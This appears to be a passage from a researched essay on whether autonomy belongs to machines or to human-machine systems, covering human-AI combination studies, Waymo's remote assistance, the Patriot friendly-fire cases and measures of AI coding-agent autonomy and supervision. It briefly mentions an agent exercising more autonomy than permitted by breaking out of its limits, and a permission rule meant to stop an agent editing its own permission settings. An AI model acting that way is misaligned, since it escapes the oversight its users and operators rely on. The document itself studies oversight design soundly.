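*The machine as a partner* takes a middle position. It presents PRODEC, another design method, which its developers used to plan how fighter pilots would work with virtual assistants. They call the machine a "partner" rather than a "teammate" because a partner is associated with a team without being a member of it. Their work is mostly about method and doesn't settle whether the approach improves results.

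The "undo" command in a word processor suggests that autonomy need not be a part inside the machine. The command isn't autonomous in any sense, since it reverses the last change only when told to. But it makes the writer more autonomous, because someone who can undo a mistake needs less help from other people. An automatic spelling corrector does more by itself but can leave the writer with more mistakes to fix.

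### People and AI, together and apart

The Defense Science Board held that the best capabilities come from people and machines working together. Shneiderman expects his approach to "dramatically increase human performance". Both give examples, but neither compares how well people alone, machines alone and the two together do the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did in combination. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, the researchers registered their plan for the systematic review in advance. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

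On average, the combination of person and machine did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was −0.23 as measured by Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would beat about 41 per cent of the scores that the better party achieved alone, compared with 50 per cent if it were equally good.

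People often misreport the finding. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the right figure but says that combinations did worse "than either working alone". Combinations usually did better than people alone, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* explains, but rarely better than the stronger of the two. In many cases, the AI alone would have done better than the combination.

Some simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose an AI system gets 90 cases right out of 100 and a person gets 70. The person sees the AI's answers and can overrule them:

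**joint score = AI's score + mistakes the person corrects − right answers the person spoils**

If the person corrects four of the AI's mistakes but changes eight of its right answers to wrong ones, the joint score is 86, which is above the person's 70 but below the AI's 90. The person raises the AI's score only by correcting more answers than they spoil, which is hard when the AI has made only ten mistakes.

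The type of task also mattered. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the study's authors work, combinations were more promising where people did better than AI alone, and in tasks that involved creating content such as text or images. Since the overall result was a loss, the losses must have come mainly from other cases, including those where the AI was already better. One plausible reason is that a person who knows more than the AI is usually better at recognizing and ignoring its bad suggestions than a person who knows less.

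The comparison is demanding because it sets the combination against whichever did better alone, the person or the machine, and often nobody knows which that will be until the experiment is over. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its software are more accurate may reasonably use both. Luck can also slightly inflate the better performer's score, especially in small experiments.

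A bigger limitation for the joint view is that experiments had to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together to be included, so they had to use tasks that either could attempt alone. That rules out tasks like the one with the hose. The simulated Atlas couldn't recognise the hose and the operator could pick it up only through the robot, so either alone would have scored nothing. In the terms of Coactive Design, the experiments mostly involved soft dependencies, where help is optional, while the board's claim is strongest where the dependencies are hard.

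The review also averages over whatever arrangements the experimenters chose, so it doesn't show how well people and AI would do if someone had first worked out what each needed to observe, predict and direct. Supporters of Coactive Design could fairly argue that the results show how badly people and machines work together when nobody has designed for it, but they would still have to show that their method turns the loss into a gain.

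### Newer systems

All of these experiments appeared by the middle of 2023, so they tested much weaker AI than people use now. Results with current AI could be better or worse. If the pattern in the older studies holds, people and AI together will do worse than AI alone more often as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But people have had more practice working with AI, and creative tasks, where the combinations looked more promising, are now a common use.

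The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more recent study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of medical professionals or AI systems alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved its results, as did adding a person to a group of models. Groups with several of each did best.

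Adding AI to a group of people can improve its results because people and AI make different mistakes. If three doctors each diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right in 89.6 per cent of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right in only 80 per cent, no better than one doctor alone. An AI model that fails on different cases from the doctors can therefore make the group more accurate even if it is no more accurate than they are.

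This supports the board's claim about results, but with much less teamwork than the board had in mind. The doctors' and the AI's errors can cancel out without the doctors watching, predicting or directing the AI. Close cooperation could even reduce the benefit, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its mistakes. The evidence also comes from written cases, which are much simpler than real patients.

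Calvert and colleagues compared their door-opening robot, Alex, which people teach step by step, with robots that learn mostly from practice in simulation. Alex went through a push door in 34 seconds, and they judge it competitive with the learned systems. However, they took the other robots' figures from published papers, and the robots and doors were different. Both kinds of robot also work alone once prepared, so the comparison doesn't show whether an operator's help during the task would improve results.

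### Joint systems that do worse

In a three-legged race, two people run with their ankles tied together. They have to watch each other, anticipate each other's steps and adjust, and the rules don't let either finish alone. They form a joint system, but they run slower than either would alone.

How well people and machines perform together therefore neither proves nor refutes the joint view of autonomy. A decision that depends on both a person and an AI system is joint even when the AI would have made a better one alone. And although the mixed groups of diagnosticians were the most accurate, each member could have made a diagnosis without the others, and the groups' success came from counting votes.

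On these results, the board's claim is a good guide for designers when neither party can do the task alone, as with the hose, or when their mistakes differ and someone can combine their answers sensibly. It is a poor guide when the machine is already better and the person mainly overrules it. An interdependence table can show where a person could help, but only a trial that includes the machine alone will show whether the help is worth having.

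Designers may still want to keep a person involved for other reasons, such as to stop a drone or an AI agent that goes wrong. An average score may be a poor measure of that benefit, because the failures people worry about most are rare. But if the person also makes everyday results worse, that is a drawback of the safeguard, and designers may be able to reduce it by letting the person stop the machine without requiring them to approve every decision.

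## How much human work lies behind machines called autonomous?

The Predator drone had no pilot on board but needed a large staff on the ground. The Defense Science Board estimated in 2012 that about 170 people supported each combat air patrol, which keeps one drone over an area around the clock. Drones also increased the number of analysts by 30 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the data the drones collected reached soldiers on foot. The board finished gathering its information in October 2011, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so these figures don't show how many people a drone needs today.

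Some of those 170 people would have had much the same jobs without the Predator. A crewed aircraft also needs mechanics, planners and people to study its pictures, and filling one post day and night takes at least four people working ordinary weeks. The board blamed some of the extra staff on the machines' limitations, but better flying software would have done little to reduce the analysts' work. A drone that can stay up longer without help sends back more video for someone to watch, and the board listed this data overload among its five trade-offs.

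The board still hoped to need fewer staff by letting one person run several aircraft for at least large parts of a mission. It also thought unmanned machines were valuable mainly for extending what people could do, rather than for replacing them. On that view, a large staff might simply be what it takes to watch a road for 24 hours, which no single crew in a cockpit could do.

### Seventy people and 3,000 taxis

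Driverless taxis are a better test because the company running them does want to replace the driver. Waymo has "remote assistance agents" who help its cars from a distance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

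That comes to 43 cars per agent, but this ratio understates how much the cars rely on people, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. If a moving car averages 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, about 1,600 cars are on the road at any moment, or 23 per agent.

The same numbers put a limit on how much the agents can be doing:

**70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week**

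**400,000 rides ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 34 rides per agent-hour**

Agents who never paused could therefore spend an average of about 106 seconds on each ride. At 15 miles an hour, people would need about 267,000 hours a week to drive those four million miles, more than 20 times the agents' hours, so the agents can't be driving the cars. These figures don't show how often the agents help, since 106 seconds is enough to answer several short questions.

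Agents are also only a small part of Waymo's staff. The company employs or pays for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and professional drivers who test the technology. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports research finding that, across the business, taking the driver out of the car shifts work to other roles.

### What the remote staff may do

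In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Their answers show that "remote assistance" covers several different powers.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A truck signals for help with problems such as an unusual road closure, and acts on the reply only if it can do so safely. If nobody replies, the truck must be able to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Tesla's letter describes more extensive powers, including direct control as a last resort.

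| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths round obstacles | No, but a few can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which nobody had done outside training |
| Aurora | Give the truck information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, or approve the car's own proposals | No |
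| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or back | Yes, in rare cases, taking over at 2 mph or less and driving at up to 10 mph |

Advice is safer than remote driving partly because signals take time to travel. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its agents abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 11 feet in that time. The delay hardly matters when the question is whether a road is closed, but it matters a great deal when a child runs into the road, so Waymo leaves emergency braking to the car.

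The published figures can't show whether each car needs fewer people as the fleet grows. Waymo kept such numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, so there is no earlier ratio for comparison. Waymo's letter says that the rate of requests per mile has fallen materially, but doesn't give the rate. The company was then operating in six cities. By September it was in 13 metropolitan areas and still did not disclose the exact size of its local fleets, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

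Ratios from elsewhere are also hard to interpret. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and later relaxed the rule. A ratio set by law reflects regulators' caution, and perhaps their worry about taxi drivers' jobs, rather than how much help the cars need.

### A blackout and a school bus

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that requests began to surge at about five in the afternoon and the agents' replies slowed. Some cars sat at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

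Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and over 96 per cent of all stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But the city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

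Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases that day. If so, many of the waiting cars probably had the self-sufficiency to cross but lacked the self-directedness, because Waymo had designed them to wait for a person's confirmation. An average staffing level is also a poor guide to a day like this. Seventy people can serve thousands of cars when the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout the cars all request the same confirmation at once.

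Waymo has since built a system that marks an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests to agents less often. Each car now depends less on an agent's answer, but the whole fleet depends on a person or another system marking the right area.

In the second case, the agent answered promptly but incorrectly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

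The car had stopped correctly, and the human's answer led it to act wrongly, which shows how a person can make the joint result worse than the machine's own. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems fair. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is badly placed to overrule the answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain. People had already found fault with the machine's part in the work, though. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles after other incidents with school buses.

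### Why the engineering standard avoids the word

SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines the car industry's six levels of driving automation. It lists "autonomous" among the terms engineers should avoid. The April 2021 edition was still current in 2026.

According to the standard, researchers in robotics and AI long used "autonomous" for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later broadened the word to cover everything such a system does, so that it meant little more than "automated". This looser use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside communication or cooperation for important functions, such as collecting data. If it does, the standard's preferred term is "cooperative". The standard also says that even the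 most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, since they follow algorithms and their users' commands.

Unlike the worry that names like "Autopilot" make drivers careless, this objection would apply even if nobody misunderstood the word, because engineers need to know what happens when the connection fails.

By this test, a Waymo car is hard to classify. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving safely until it finds a place to pull over. If so, the car drives safely on its own, but it may need a person's help to get its passenger to the destination. The same car could be autonomous in avoiding collisions and cooperative in completing the trip.

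A vehicle's J3016 level doesn't show much about how much outside help it gets either. A Level 4 vehicle does all of the driving within a limited area and handles its own failures without a person taking over. It is at Level 4 whether it gets advice from a person once a month or once a mile. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general consensus that the standard deals inadequately with how people and machines work together, but adds that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. People also still treat the levels as a ranking, although the standard says they are only names.

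### Operators with a minute to decide

A large human staff doesn't guarantee that people are in charge. The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. The software classified the returning Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed the display, and fired.

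The Defense Science Board cites research on the Patriot missile system by John Hawley and Anna Mares when it mentions deaths from friendly fire. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for the army, argued that its designers and users had automated its control functions without thinking enough about how this would affect the operators. Their job had become watching a machine that was usually right, and their training hadn't prepared them to recognise when it was wrong.

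That Patriot battery had a full crew. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who approves each strike by pressing a button reflexively exercises little or no judgement. The paper distinguishes direct control, such as a person's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which comes from design and testing that give people reason to trust it. The Patriot crew had direct control but could make little use of it without the knowledge or time to question the display. Better testing might have caught the misclassification before the war, and better training might have led someone to doubt it. The incidents therefore support the board's view that engineers should design the operator's job along with the machine. The machine was also at fault,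 since its software made the first mistake.

### From the seabed to the Moon

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has worked on deep-sea expeditions, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that people's roles shift as machines become more capable. For decades, oceanographers reached the seabed in Alvin, a small submarine that holds a pilot and two scientists. Jason, a robot on a long cable, let them stay on the ship. Pilots and scientists watched the same pictures in a control room, so more people could take part in a dive than could fit in Alvin. Later robots had no cable and could survey the seabed alone for hours. People planned the route before the dive and studied the data afterward.

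The Apollo lunar module's computer could in principle have landed it automatically. On all six landings, the commander took over part of the job near the surface, typically to choose a better spot, while the computer still turned the movements of his hand controller into thruster firings. Hundreds of people in Houston followed each descent, and programmers had decided much of what the computer would do years earlier.

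Mindell's cases are good evidence that advances in autonomy don't always remove an equal amount of human work, but weaker evidence that human work never disappears. All of them are expensive expeditions whose purpose is for people to find things out, so we would expect people to stay involved. When buttons replaced lift operators, most of the operators' work disappeared, though mechanics still had to maintain the lifts. Waymo's taxis seem to fall between these cases. Some of the driver's work has moved to depots and control rooms, but on the rough figures above, 267,000 hours of driving have been replaced by about 12,000 hours of remote advice, plus an unknown number of hours in other jobs.

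### What a headcount proves

A headcount shows that a taxi service or a drone patrol depends on people, but this dependence doesn't settle whether the autonomy belongs to the machine or to the people and machines together.

That depends on who does which task. In another case that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car braked but still hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, who had minor injuries. The car braked without human help because there was no time for any. The response afterwards was joint work, in which an agent in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. The decision to pass the bus in Austin was also joint, since the car sent a question and a person answered it wrongly. The number of agents on the payroll would be the same for all three tasks, even though people helped with only two of them.

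The number of people on duty does not prove how autonomous a machine is. A music box needs no staff while it plays, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The count also leaves out the engineers and testers who do much of the human work behind any machine before it starts running.

We would learn more from knowing how often the cars request help and how often the answer changes what they do. Markey's office asked for both numbers, but all seven companies declined to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests isn't material, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a reasonable argument against relying on the number of requests, but it makes it more important to know how often an answer changes what the car does.

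California's new rules will help only a little. They require companies to report "immobilizations", in which a car stuck in a traffic lane needs someone to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits at a junction for advice and then drives on doesn't count, so companies wouldn't have to report most of the long stops during the blackout. A company could learn more by replaying real requests in a simulator, withholding the agents' answers from some cars, and counting how many of those cars do the right thing anyway.

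## What does the use of AI agents show about where autonomy lies?

The taxi companies wouldn't say how often their remote staff step in. Developers of AI agents have published much more, because software can log every file an agent opens, every command it runs and every time a person stops it. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one closely studied agent. A user describes a fault or a new feature in ordinary words, and Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs tests until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

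Researchers measure the autonomy of AI agents by the hardest tasks they can complete alone, by the role left to the user, or by what happens when people use them. The same agent can score high on one measure and low on another.

### The hardest task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI agents by their time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled programmers and security specialists and records how long they take on a set of tasks. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at work that takes a person two hours.

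The two hours measure how hard the task is for a person, though people often take them to mean that the agent can run by itself for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The estimates are also rough. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to over 20. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for programming.

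Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the strongest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They do worse at work that requires judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

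Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, count steps instead of hours, because the time a person takes depends on that person's skill as well as on the task. They group tasks by the number of distinct steps, k, and calculate the agent's success rate for each group. If H is the success rate that the user requires, then:

**autonomy = the largest k at which the success rate is at least H**

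Suppose an agent completes 95 per cent of one-step tasks, 88 per cent of two-step tasks, 81 per cent of three-step tasks and 60 per cent of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is three for a user who needs 80 per cent success, but one for a user who needs 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues also examined 43 sets of test tasks and found a heavy emphasis on computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6 per cent of American workers, so evidence that an agent is highly autonomous often reflects its ability to program.

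Both measures fit the component view, since they treat autonomy as an ability of the agent. But that component includes more than the model. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools and runs it step by step, and Wang and colleagues found signs that the choice of such software affects results on programming tests.

People also contribute to these tests by writing self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a definite standard of success. This preparation provides the conditions for the agent to act, much as putting sugar in water provides the conditions for it to dissolve. A supporter of the joint view could say that people have done part of the job in advance, but the agent must still complete the task.

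### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with one agent asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
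|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises pages when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work and edit a shared document, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and the user comments on its plan and sources |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only for such things as a password or a final yes to the format |
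| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log or switch it off |

The model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. Developers can give a very capable agent little autonomy, or give a weak one a lot if its job is simple.

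*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that maintains computer services, similarly calls autonomy "an authority property". An agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it learns to choose its own diagnostic searches, but it still has no authority to change anything.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which scientists use agents to run large computations, and a setting determines what an agent may do without asking. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before it writes elsewhere in the user's home directory or submits a computation. The rule about other files is there partly to stop the agent from editing its own permission settings without approval.

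The test that Feng and colleagues propose fits their definition poorly. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. This measures the agent's ability by finding the least help it needs. Suppose an agent can do everything alone, but its developers make it wait for approval. It is at level four by the definition, but could reach level five in the test if the evaluator removed the approval requirement.

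Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, object that designers can't choose an agent's autonomy independently of its powers. They argue that the more freely an agent runs, the fewer of its mistakes people will correct, so designers should limit what it can do. A simple calculation supports them. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98 per cent of the time and nobody corrects it, it has about a 36 per cent chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes. If someone corrects half of its mistakes, that chance rises to about 60 per cent. This is a good reason to decide an agent's autonomy and its powers together, but the two are still different things.

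### One fault, three arrangements

Suppose a theatre's booking website drops the accents from customers' names. Fixing this takes an agent 20 actions, such as opening a file or running a test. Without help, the agent succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. After 14 actions it reaches a question that its instructions don't cover, which is whether to correct the names already on file. The theatre could use the same agent in three ways.

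| | Approval of every step | Help on request | No supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without help | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
| What the agent may do | Propose an action and wait | Act, and ask when unsure | Act freely within the project |
| Longest run of actions without a person | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| Who decides about the old names | A person | A person, because the agent asks | The agent |

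A test like METR's would give the agent the same score in all three columns. Feng and colleagues' scale would put the columns at different levels, and a log of the work would contain runs of 1, 14 and 20 actions. The three methods measure different things, so their results don't conflict.

*Capacity*, or self-sufficiency, is what the agent can do without help on a given task in given surroundings. *Permission*, or self-directedness, is what people and the product's settings let it do without asking. *Exercised autonomy* is how much the agent actually does without help or direction on a particular occasion.

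An agent can exercise less autonomy than it is permitted, by stopping to ask when it may act freely, or more, by breaking out of its limits. In the economic model in Caro-Burnett's *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), the product sets a ceiling on how much of a task the user may delegate. The AI can decline the work and the user can keep all of it, so there may be no delegation even when the ceiling is high.

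Surveys often fail to separate what an agent can do from how people use and supervise it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of teams in a software organisation, reports that 32 of 33 people said their agent could execute actions such as editing files. The question didn't cover whether they used that ability or how closely they supervised it. Ten people answered a single-choice version. One said that the agent acted unsupervised, three that it needed approval and two that it couldn't act, while four weren't sure.

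The component view is right about capacity, because the agent would keep it at another theatre with the same kind of website. Permission comes from the people who run the agent and those who built the product. Exercised autonomy is the strongest candidate for a joint property, because it depends on the agent's ability, how readily it asks people for input and what they do when it asks. In the relational schema, exercised autonomy is what x does without y on task z in conditions C, and changing any of the four can change how much autonomy is exercised.

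### What people let Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how AI agents are used. It draws partly on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and partly on a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Anthropic could see these actions only in isolation, so it couldn't tell how they combined into larger tasks.

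The company measured how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. But the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

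More experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This makes sense because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervised.

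The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. If people who distrust the agent tend to stop using it, average trust would be higher among experienced users even if no individual came to trust it more.

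Claude Code also limits the autonomy it exercises. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent). These figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

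In the sample of customers' agents, 73 per cent of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

### Claude as the judge

Anthropic could time the turns directly, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify how complex each task was, whether a person was involved, how risky an action was and why work stopped. When the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 73 per cent figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of people actively steering. But a customer's staff might also review the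 work later, which Claude couldn't detect.

The sample also has limitations. Software engineering accounts for almost half of the actions, and a job with hundreds of small steps counts far more than one with three. Programming is unusually easy to supervise from a distance because people can test the result before they use it. Lawyers or doctors might never hand over approval in the same way.

Anthropic has an interest in the findings too. It sells Claude, and the study suggests that its customers could safely delegate more. Anthropic also advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, which would make Claude Code slower to use. The company does report facts that don't help its case, such as a fall in the length of the longest turns after mid-January, but it chose the questions. Anthropic itself says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026)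 that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' questions rather than those of outside researchers. It has since let three outside groups design studies of its data, though it still collected the data for them.

### Smooth growth and new models

Anthropic argues that the autonomy agents exercise depends on more than the model, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. The company suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part.

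The conclusion is very likely true, but smooth growth is weak evidence for it. Users don't all switch to a new model on release day, so a sudden improvement in the model could produce a gradual rise in use. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week. And a better model may finish the same work faster, which shortens turns and could hide the effect of people giving it harder tasks.

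The fall in the length of the longest turns after mid-January is better evidence, because the models are unlikely to have become less capable. Anthropic suggests that the number of users had doubled and that people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, exercised autonomy fell because the users and their tasks changed, while the models' capacity stayed the same or grew.

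But the fall also shows that turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. An agent that waits half an hour for a slow test has a long turn but makes no decisions during it, while another agent could make dozens of decisions redesigning a website in five minutes.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic also says that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. This assumes, as the component view does, that a model has the capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Yet Anthropic says in a footnote to the same study that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system", and concludes that the model, the user and the product construct autonomy together.

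These statements are compatible if the overhang is about capacity, which belongs to the model and its tools, and the footnote is about exercised autonomy. Someone who applied the joint view to both couldn't describe an overhang, because the machine would have no capacity of its own for people to leave unused.

It is harder to say whether the overhang is large. Anthropic compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. They might show no gap, since an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes the person five hours in 43 minutes.

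The median of 45 seconds doesn't prove much either, because people may simply have had small jobs, which wouldn't mean they distrusted the agent. To find an overhang, researchers would need cases where people kept control of a long task that the agent could have done well alone.

Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who intervened less did not get worse results, so some of the earlier interventions may have been unnecessary. But a better model would also need fewer interventions, so the drop could equally reflect improvement in the model.

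Tests on ordinary office work also give people a reason to hold back. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI. None of the models, including the two that lead the group's overall ranking, met the standard it expects of an employee. The overhang is therefore more plausible for programming than for work in general.

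### Planning, execution and expertise

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude's control over execution is close to what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy.

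How users and Claude divide decisions affects how much Claude does between messages. Each message led to about eight actions when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

Agents also took more actions per message when the user knew more about the task. A novice's message typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, which is 140 per cent more. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert came with 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent over all four steps.

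Even the smaller gap matters for the joint view, because models of the same family did more on their own when they worked for people who knew what to ask for. However, Claude judged the users' expertise from the same conversations, so it may have rated people as more expert partly because the work went well.

### Who presses the button

Claude Code had by default asked users to approve commands and edits. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a program would do most of this checking on several plans. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, explains that new sessions on those plans have started this way since 14 August unless users had fixed another setting. Because the change needed no new model, it shows more clearly than a gradual increase would that an agent's freedom can grow while its capacity stays the same.

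The company's reason was that people had stopped paying attention. They approved 97 per cent of permission requests, up from the 93 per cent reported in March in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Yet Vonk notes that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them. People seem to have real control over plans but very little over single commands, which fits the division between planning and execution in the follow-up study.

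The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, describes an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research supplier. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks, and partway through, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automatic check stopped it in 937 cases (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after more than 50 requests.

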